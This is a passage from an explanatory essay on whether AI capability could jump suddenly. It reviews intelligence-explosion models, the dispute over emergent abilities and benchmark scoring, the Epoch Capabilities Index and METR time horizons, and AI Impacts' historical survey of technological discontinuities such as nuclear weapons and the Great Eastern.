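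Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that an explosion is possible only if extra thinking can readily substitute for that computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

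The best objection, made by AI Impacts, is that feedback loops have been common in history but have very rarely moved fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier that technically started a feedback loop in photocopier research, which died out almost at once. Even so, the paper gives roughly even odds that AI research would accelerate itself.

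AI Impacts said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would make the argument strong. Such models now exist, and they make an explosion plausible but not the default outcome. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly that Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. The gain for a step of that size would be 9%, based on a figure they consider very likely too generous. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, though he finds the possibility credible.

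### A last missing part

Some abilities depend on several others all working. Suppose a long project requires planning, coding, checking, communication and memory, and fails if any one of them does. An AI is 95% reliable at each of the first four, but its memory works only 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes 4% of projects. Perfecting the first four abilities would raise that to just 5%, while making memory as reliable as the others would raise it to 77%. If a laboratory made that improvement to memory in one step, a system that had seemed nearly useless at long projects would become good at them.

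The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as a possible mechanism, since shortcomings in them may be holding AI back in a way that never hindered people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there may be a dozen candidates for the missing part, and that the laboratory that finds it could pull ahead of the others. Memory is a plausible candidate because GPT-5 did badly on that part of the psychometric tests.

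If they are right, scores on the separate abilities should rise for years while success on whole projects stays low. We can also test whether a particular ability is the last one missing, before anyone improves it in the AI, by having a person supply it. For example, a human assistant could keep perfect notes for the AI. If the pair suddenly succeeds at most projects, memory may be the last missing ability, but if they still fail at most of them, it is not.

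The possibility of such help is also a reason not to expect a jump. AI Impacts argues that people can usually combine a new technology with their own abilities, so some of the value of the complete system arrives before the technology can replace all of those abilities. It admits that this doesn't work for every ability. A computer that thinks fast but can't steer a car can't make a human driver think faster, and an AI that has to wait for a human to take notes works at a human pace.

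The weak part may also improve gradually. If the reliability of memory rose from 5% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 95%, the share of projects the AI completes would rise from 4% to 20%, 41%, 61% and then 77%. Progress would be fast, with no leap at the end. Anyone who predicts a jump from a missing part therefore has to explain why the part will arrive all at once.

#### One simple algorithm

Intelligence may rest on a single simple idea. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think so, including that evolution found intelligence relatively quickly and that the thinking needed to play the board game Go may cover a large share of other intellectual work. Finding such an idea might cause a jump in AI ability. But if today's deep learning is already that idea, further progress depends mostly on more hardware, which usually improves more steadily.

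Grace's group replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, the chance that any one of them will is probably low, though this base rate doesn't rule a jump out. To change their minds, someone would have to show both that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

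The history of the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, supports both sides. Researchers invented it in 2017, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it matured in 2022. They concede that it wasn't a very big improvement over its competitors on researchers' graphs, but AI still became far more useful. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer's advantage is relatively small with little computing power and large with a lot. A small experiment could therefore have underrated it. But its effects took five years to build up, which gave observers some time to notice.

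AI Impacts also has an economic argument against sudden gains in value. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets went just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, with no great jump in value for money. The argument depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is, so it is much weaker for an idea that nobody knows to look for. Such an idea is also the hardest to predict from the trend.

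### A jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the crucial difference between minds is one of kind. Electronics offers a simple example of what he calls a jump to universality. AND and OR gates are basic circuits that combine yes-or-no signals. However many of them we connect, we can't build a circuit that turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes". A NOT gate does this, and once we add NOT gates, we can build a circuit for every possible rule that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. More gates let us build larger circuits, but we don't need any other type.

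Deutsch makes a similar claim about explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper did before. If we lack something that no such aid could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers that claim an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that any true AI would also be a universal explainer, and expects it to arrive "in a jump to universality, starting from something much less powerful".

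On this view, chatbots might imitate people better every year without getting any closer to thinking, so a rising score on a test of imitation would not be a warning of the jump. The better sign would be an AI's ability to create new explanations, which should be absent before the jump and have no fixed limit afterwards.

Readers who commented on the post object that no real mind is strictly universal, because that would require unlimited memory. A big enough difference in memory or speed may then amount to a difference in kind. Pencil and paper don't fully solve the problem, because someone could work through a perfect simulation of a brain, one written step at a time, without understanding what the brain was thinking about. There is also no obvious way to test whether people are universal, since we can't list the explanations we are unable to think of.

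A jump in what a system can do in principle may also change very little in practice. A universal explainer that needed a thousand years for each new theory would have crossed Deutsch's threshold without anyone noticing. Its effects would depend on its speed, memory and cost, which all vary by degree.

Recent AI makes the claim harder to defend. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a line of systems that began with chatbots, which Deutsch said were not a path to AI however well they imitated people. He could reply that a proof isn't an explanation in his sense, or that the jump happened along the way. But if it did, there was no obvious break that everyone recognised.

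### Why at the human level?

None of these mechanisms puts the threshold at the human level without a further argument. In Turing's picture, the critical point lies inside the human range, with most people below it. A group may also be critical even if none of its members is. If people have half a new idea on average for each one they hear, and tell each new idea to three others, each idea leads to 1.5 more.

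Good changed his threshold between 1962 and 1965. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and thought that a small percentage increase in cost would take it to the level of "the baby Newton and better". Once educated, the improved machine could design its successor, and science would develop explosively. By 1965, his threshold was a machine that far surpassed every person alive. If he was right that an ordinary baby and a baby Newton are so close together, the exact threshold hardly matters, because AI would cross the whole human range quickly. Someone who believes in a human-level threshold needs this sort of argument, but the claim that the human range is narrow would need its own evidence.

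For AI research, the relevant comparison is with the people who do it now. AI may be able to take over much of their work while it is still worse than most adults at cooking or office administration, and AI Impacts expect the loop could start well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general. AI may not even have to match researchers at everything. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

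A missing part could turn up at any level of ability, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know where the thresholds are. AI might need a model three or four times larger, or an entirely different design and a decade of research. Deutsch comes closest to placing a threshold at humanity, since in an essay for the Oxford Martin School he treats human thought as different in kind from that of apes. But every human who can explain things is above his threshold, however slow or badly educated. An AI could cross it while performing far worse than a typical adult, or outperform most people on most tests without crossing it.

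## Choosing a measure that does not create or hide the jump

To check any of these mechanisms against data, we need a measure of AI ability. A bad measure can make steady progress look sudden or hide a real leap. A common cause of such distortions is a test that gives no partial credit.

Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. An AI that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

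| Accuracy per step | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95 moves the score from 11% to 35% to 60%. The AI has become only a little more reliable at each step, but someone who saw only the scores might think it had suddenly learned the task.

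The same scoring can hide a jump. If the accuracy per step suddenly doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, the AI would go from almost never completing the task to completing it 0.6% of the time. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would probably score zero both before and after the jump.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued about this problem in language models since 2022. As these models get larger, their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text, falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published results that did not follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

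"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted models' scores against the computation used to train them. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

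Wei and colleagues themselves suspected that the scoring might explain the jump. On six of the tasks, larger models gave the right answers a higher probability even among the small models that still scored near chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because the jump also appeared on some multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

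Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this suspicion in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They gave four GPT-3 models two kinds of arithmetic problem and scored the same answers in two ways. Ability appeared suddenly in the larger models when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong digits instead. They also repeated the all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance, so its apparent score of zero had come from using too few questions.

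They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests with 39 preferred scoring methods. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases in Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, came from two of those methods, both all-or-nothing. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they rescored the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump in a family of image-compression networks that had improved smoothly, by counting an image as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

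These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, and did so in some of the best-known cases. They don't show that 92% of the claimed abilities would vanish, because Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the models whose outputs they had. They acknowledge that language models may still have emergent abilities. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that their statistical test for a jump is too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would fail it, though most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, where scores jump even under continuous measures.

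### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Later work found real turning points. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores rose from the start as training loss fell. The other four were two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, models of three sizes all stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 11%. The turning point remained when they rescored the two exams with continuous measures.

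After the turning point, though, scores climbed gradually, so this is a change of slope rather than a jump. The 2.2 figure also doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how the software divides it up.

Luck can also make a gradual change look like a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that could do this and a group that could not, even under a continuous error score. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. If 20% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after, a laboratory that trains one model of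 each size may well see two failures and then a success, and report a jump.

Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the odds themselves. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, so the skill had a real minimum size. But most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, and a laboratory with one model per size would probably have placed the threshold there.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied individual training runs of Pythia, a family of small open models, using saved copies from ten seeds at each of five sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive saved copies. The jump came earlier, on average, in larger models.

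At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the components that pick out which earlier words matter for the next one, developed a useful pattern. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence of a real change inside the model. But the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and the skills are very narrow.

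A sudden change may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They extrapolated this shift back to almost no examples to estimate when the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases they could do this with models trained using only a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. They tested the method on abilities that larger models already had, which is easier than predicting an unknown one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting scores on particular tasks as a challenge, even with carefully chosen measures.

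*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, reports disagreement over whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. All-or-nothing scoring, short tests and single training runs explain many of the reported jumps, but individual models do learn some skills abruptly.

Neither result is much evidence for a human-level threshold. The turning points in these experiments mostly come where a model first does better than guessing, far below human performance. And if general ability consists of thousands of small skills that a model learns suddenly, each at its own random time, the total should rise fairly smoothly.

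### When partial credit is worthless

Snell and colleagues also reply that in many practical settings, people care about all-or-nothing success. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number correct doesn't pay any of the bill. For someone who needs all ten steps of a task completed, the rise from 11% to 60% is real, and a smooth curve of accuracy per step would not show it.

This is a threshold effect, like the island 45 km offshore. It supports the claim that effects can be abrupt, but it does not show a jump in the AI itself.

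How abrupt the effects are depends on whether people can catch mistakes. If they can easily recognise a correct answer, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an AI that completes 35% of tasks on one attempt will complete 73% within three, so it becomes useful well before it is reliable. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it almost never fails, with an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate could transform the world. The same rise in score could therefore have very different effects in the two jobs.

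### Combining many tests into one scale

Even with partial credit, a single benchmark can distinguish models only over a limited range of ability. Two models of different ability may both score 0% if the questions are too hard for them, or both score 100% if the questions are too easy. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in choosing how hard to make 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test is precise over a narrow range of ability. Varying their difficulty widely extends that range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

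Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It resembles item response theory, a statistical approach to exams in which the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

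probability of success = logistic(a(ability − difficulty)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The ECI applies the formula to a model's score on a whole benchmark rather than to a single question. It gives each model one number for ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, a, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. If a is 1, a model scores 27% when its ability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when it is one unit above and 88% when it is two units above.

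This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose both benchmarks below have a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

The easy benchmark puts B two units above A. The hard benchmark puts B one unit below its difficulty and C one unit above it, so C is two units above B and four above A. In practice a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

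The S-shaped curve in the formula also shows how an ordinary benchmark can create a false human-level threshold. Suppose a test is just hard enough for a typical person to score 50%, and AI ability rises by one unit a year. AI scores in successive years would then be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The largest yearly gains come just before and just after AI reaches human level, although its ability is rising at a constant rate. The ECI corrects for this if real scores follow the assumed curve.

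Reducing each AI model to a single number hides its uneven capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. They accepted this simplification because they wanted to see how well the simplest formula would work.

### Scales without natural units

The ECI's zero and unit size are arbitrary, but this is no more of a problem than it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. GPT-5 had an ability of about 2.65 in the original paper and scores 150 on the public index because Epoch AI chose to fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis objects, more seriously, that equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in ability.

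On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Those sizes come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumed. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores just as well, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

The problem is easiest to see by comparing the ECI with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index began. Here are some invented figures with that relationship:

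| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 |
| Time horizon (minutes) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

Progress is steady in the first row and accelerates in the second, though both rows describe the same models. Which description is right depends on what we want to measure. Minutes are real units of time, but not necessarily of ability. Lewis points out that the time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

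#### When the tests follow the models

Lewis also objects that when models outgrow the old benchmarks, researchers write new ones that can tell the latest models apart. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

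If the new tests favour the new models' strengths, the index may speed up partly because the tests have changed. METR's measure has a similar weakness because it joins a set of very short software tasks to sets of longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024. Lewis suspects that a shared flaw might explain both accelerations, so the two measures may not independently confirm a speed-up. But Lewis also says the slopes would look steeper if the newer tests really were sharper and the formula had correctly allowed for that.

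#### What survives a change of scale

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the index should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things we care about need not rise in proportion. Ho and colleagues add that the order of models broadly matches users' experience. Their estimates predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, though the method uses no information about how long tasks take. That is good evidence that the index measures something real, but it doesn't show that its steps are equal.

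Lewis concedes that a different curve would change the details more than the overall picture. Replacing each ECI score with the model's rank, which discards the size of the gaps, gives a very similar graph. Other researchers have tried switching indexes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which estimates how fast newer models erode the value of older ones, gets nearly the same rate with the ECI as with its own index. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations in academic papers, two of the main results keep the same sign when another index replaces the ECI.

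We can therefore be fairly confident that ability has risen over time, and fairly confident about which of two models is better overall unless they are close. We can't conclude that one model is twice as capable as another, or settle whether GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by more than GPT-5 improved on GPT-4. Many people thought it did, but Ho and colleagues' estimates suggested the opposite.

A sudden break is easier to defend than a gradual acceleration, because stretching a scale smoothly can bend a straight line into a curve but can't create or remove a sharp corner. The measured size of the break can still depend on the scale. Suppose that after year 5 in the table, the ECI rises by 10 points a year instead of 5. At that moment the rate of progress doubles on both scales. But over the next year, the time horizon rises by 480 minutes, six times the previous year's gain of 80. Without the break,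 it would have risen by 160, twice the previous year's gain. Comparing doublings per year before and after the break avoids this problem.

A corner in the curve is still suspect if it appears where one set of tests replaces another, because the change of tests may have created it.

### Rules to settle before looking at the data

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump still appears when the scoring, the subset of questions or the wording of the prompt changes, and whether a mechanism explains it. Most choices about scoring, questions and wording are safer to make in advance.

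1. **Match the scoring to the claim.** Use graded scores to look for a jump in ability, and complete success to look for a change in usefulness. Publish both, since a jump that appears only in the second may be a threshold effect.
2. **Choose one main analysis.** BIG-Bench offers roughly 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 families of models, or 88,000 combinations. If chance produced a jump in only one in a thousand, there would still be 88 to report.
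3. **Leave room on both sides.** The test needs enough questions below, at and above the supposed threshold to measure progress through it. A pass mark also needs alternatives. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), which studies the order in which abilities appear, uses five pass marks and two summaries that don't need one.
4. **Keep the tests fixed across the break.** Use questions that people wrote before the models in dispute existed, and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. If new tests are unavoidable, run the old and new ones side by side for a while.
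5. **Repeat the training if possible.** Several runs at each size can separate a jump in ability from a lucky seed. Nobody is likely to do this for the largest models, so a jump between two of them remains weaker evidence.
6. **Name the second scale in advance.** If a claim of acceleration holds in ECI points but not in doublings of the time horizon, or the reverse, the claim has to include the scale.

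The earlier forecast about 1,000 freelance jobs follows some of these rules. It fixes the jobs in advance and counts only complete success, which suits a claim about the economy. It would be better if it also recorded how many hours a person needs to repair each failed job. If those hours fell steadily for years before the AI passed 80%, the AI would have improved gradually, even if the number of completed jobs rose sharply in the final year.

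## Sizing a jump and comparing it with the history of technology

A good measure can show that AI made a jump, but to judge whether the jump was unusual, we also need a way to size it and a record of how often other technologies have made jumps that big. Katja Grace's group worked on both from 2015 to 2020 in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

### Converting a surprise into years

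The procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes in detail, has six main steps:

1. Pick a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and collect its record values with their dates.
2. For each new record, choose the stretch of earlier records that best represents the trend up to then. Decide whether that trend is linear, rising by the same amount each year, or exponential, rising by the same percentage.
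3. Calculate the average rate of progress over that stretch.
4. Work out how many years the old trend would have needed to reach the new record, and subtract the years that actually passed since the last one.
5. Report the result if it is more than 10 years, and call it large if it is more than 100.
6. Judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real surprise. If so, the jump is "robust".

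Suppose a record stands at 50, has lately grown by about 5 a year, and jumps to 1,000. On a linear trend of 5 a year, the extra 950 would have taken 190 years. On an exponential trend of 10% a year, it would have taken only about 31, because 50 × 1.1³¹ is roughly 1,000. If the jump took one year, we subtract that year and get 189 or 30. The jump therefore counts as large if we assume the linear trend, but moderate if we assume the exponential one.

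Both trends predict 55 for the next year, so the latest figures don't show which one is right. Older figures might, since the record five years earlier would have been 25 on the linear trend and 31 on the exponential one. When the history is ambiguous, AI Impacts leans towards the exponential trend, which here makes the jump look smaller.

The subtraction in step 4 means that catching up after a long pause doesn't count. If a record stands for a century and somebody then makes a century's progress at once, the size of the jump is zero.

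Step 6 rules out most apparent jumps. Of the 88 jumps of more than ten years that AI Impacts measured, a researcher judged only 20 to be robust. Counts of books taken every 50 or 100 years, for example, can easily be a century ahead of a fitted curve by chance.

### What the survey found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once in at least one of those trends. They are the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), the first transatlantic telegraph (1858), the second transatlantic telegraph (1866), the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental missile (1957) and a new superconductor (1987).

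Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, and these jumps accounted for about 14% of its total progress.

The yearly rate is the chance that a given year contains a jump, while the share of progress is the chance that a given level was passed in a jump. Suppose a record climbs from 0 to 100 over a century, and 14 of those points come in a single year. A year picked at random has a 1% chance of containing the jump, but a level picked at random has a 14% chance of having been passed in it. A forecast that AI will leap past human level is about a level, so the 14% is the better starting point. However, that figure is an average across all trends. Most had no such jump, and in those that did, jumps supplied 38% of the progress.

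All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They asked the public for examples, offered a bounty and searched online for pictures of abrupt graphs. They collected about ninety suggestions and pursued those with usable data. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because the group studied some trends for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

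The yearly rate also depends on how it is averaged. Averaging the separate trends' rates gives the 0.1% figure, while pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, largely because some trends include thousands of years with poor data.

Grace expected to find more errors in the details, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. AI Impacts updated the main page in March 2021 and left the headline figures unchanged.

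### Four jumps and their causes

#### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, the best figure rose from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other plausible readings of the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

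AI Impacts traces the jump in explosive power to the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy, which made the explosion thousands of times more powerful than anyone was used to. The chain reaction's sharp threshold explains only why a slightly smaller lump of uranium wouldn't have exploded.

Early nuclear weapons may have brought no jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if we spread the cost of the whole programme over the first nine bombs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT doesn't include the rest of a conventional bomb.

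AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, so progress there tends to come in many small steps. Explosive power per dollar mattered more to buyers than power per kilogram. That is plausible for most explosives, but it understates what changed in 1945, when a single aircraft became able to destroy a city. The price per ton would have mattered little to a government facing that threat.

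The economic argument about bullets at 500 metres per second also doesn't apply to the bomb. In that argument, manufacturers know about a valuable threshold and spend more and more to reach it, but nobody had been spending to reach this one because nobody knew it existed. Only a few years before 1945, physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible. The United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised that it could, so AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that they were already worth building by the time people discovered them.

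#### The first non-stop transatlantic flight

Until 1919, the fastest way for a person to cross the Atlantic was by ship. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then flew across in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* sizes the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Aircraft had become faster gradually, over the sixteen years before they could cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing required some 1,600 miles. Their speed did not affect the Atlantic record until they could fly that far, and then all sixteen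 years of improvement appeared in the record at once.

The first intercontinental missile also far exceeded the previous speed record for delivering a weapon. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to leave at enormous speed to go far. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the aircraft trend, so missiles could not have started with slow crossings and gradually improved. Grace also points out that people could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were visibly rising faster than aircraft speeds.

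AI could produce jumps in this way too. Suppose a program drafts contracts a thousand times as fast as a lawyer but makes too many mistakes for anyone to use them. The lawyer holds the speed record for drafting a usable contract until the program becomes accurate enough, and then the record improves up to a thousandfold. Someone who had tracked the program's speed and accuracy separately would have seen two fairly smooth curves and could have estimated when the jump would happen.

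#### High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance if they are cold enough. Physicists discovered the first in 1911, and by 1986 the highest known temperature for superconductivity had risen only to just under 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much higher. Then a ceramic superconducted at 35 K in 1986, and a related one, YBCO, did so at 93 K in 1987. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the second jump at 140 years of progress at the previous rate.

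The record also rose faster after the jump. It had risen by 0.41 K a year before the new ceramics, and AI Impacts puts the rate afterwards at 5.7 K a year. If it had continued at that rate from 1987, it would have passed room temperature in about 2022.

At ordinary pressure, it did not come close. The University of Houston dates the next big record, 133 K, to 1993. That record stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that a Houston team has reached 151 K with a form of the material that stays stable for about three days when very cold. Other materials superconduct close to room temperature, but only under extreme pressure. So the faster rate lasted for decades if records set under extreme pressure count,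 but only about six years if they don't.

In the survey, fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump may be a warning of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link could come from the method. AI Impacts waits for two surprising records in a row before it accepts a faster trend, so a faster rate of progress can first show up as one or two jumps. The fast progress may also not last, as the superconductors show.

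#### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* was about six times as large by volume as any other ship of its time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lacks a long record for ships in general, so it uses the Royal Navy's largest battleships as a stand-in. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* came 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 years early by weight.

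But the navy's ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a hyperbola fits their history well. One divided by the cube of their tonnage falls in a nearly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. On this curve, ships of every size were due within about 11 years of the 1858 launch, so no ship launched then could have been much more than 11 years ahead of its time. The jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years, depending on whether we use capacity or weight.

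The forecaster Nuño Sempere gets a third answer in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Measured by length, the *Great Eastern* was about 40 years ahead, because no ship surpassed it for 41 years.

That long wait is also strong evidence against the hyperbola, at least as a forecast, because the curve fitted the past but failed almost immediately afterwards. Someone who chooses a curve after a jump can often find one steep enough to make the jump look continuous. People who expect a self-improvement loop in AI also expect accelerating growth, so they could call almost any leap continuous unless they draw their curve in advance.

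The ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years before a new owner used it to lay cable, including the second transatlantic telegraph. It was far ahead of the trend in size but not in value to its owners. Similarly, the first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages and perhaps none for long ones. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so at that rate a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

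### Famous inventions that left no jump

Many celebrated inventions produced little or no jump in the survey. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, because earlier treatments had already improved a great deal. The printing press instead sped up growth, and book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Particle accelerators and the data capacity of transatlantic cables improved fairly smoothly.

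The two AI trends were smooth as well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. The largest was four years, in 2008, and may be a quirk of the rating list, though the group's page about AGI reports a five-year jump in 2007. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved the labelling of images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend consisted of two years of contest results, so it is weak evidence. Grace notes that two AI trends aren't very many.

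### A less selective sample

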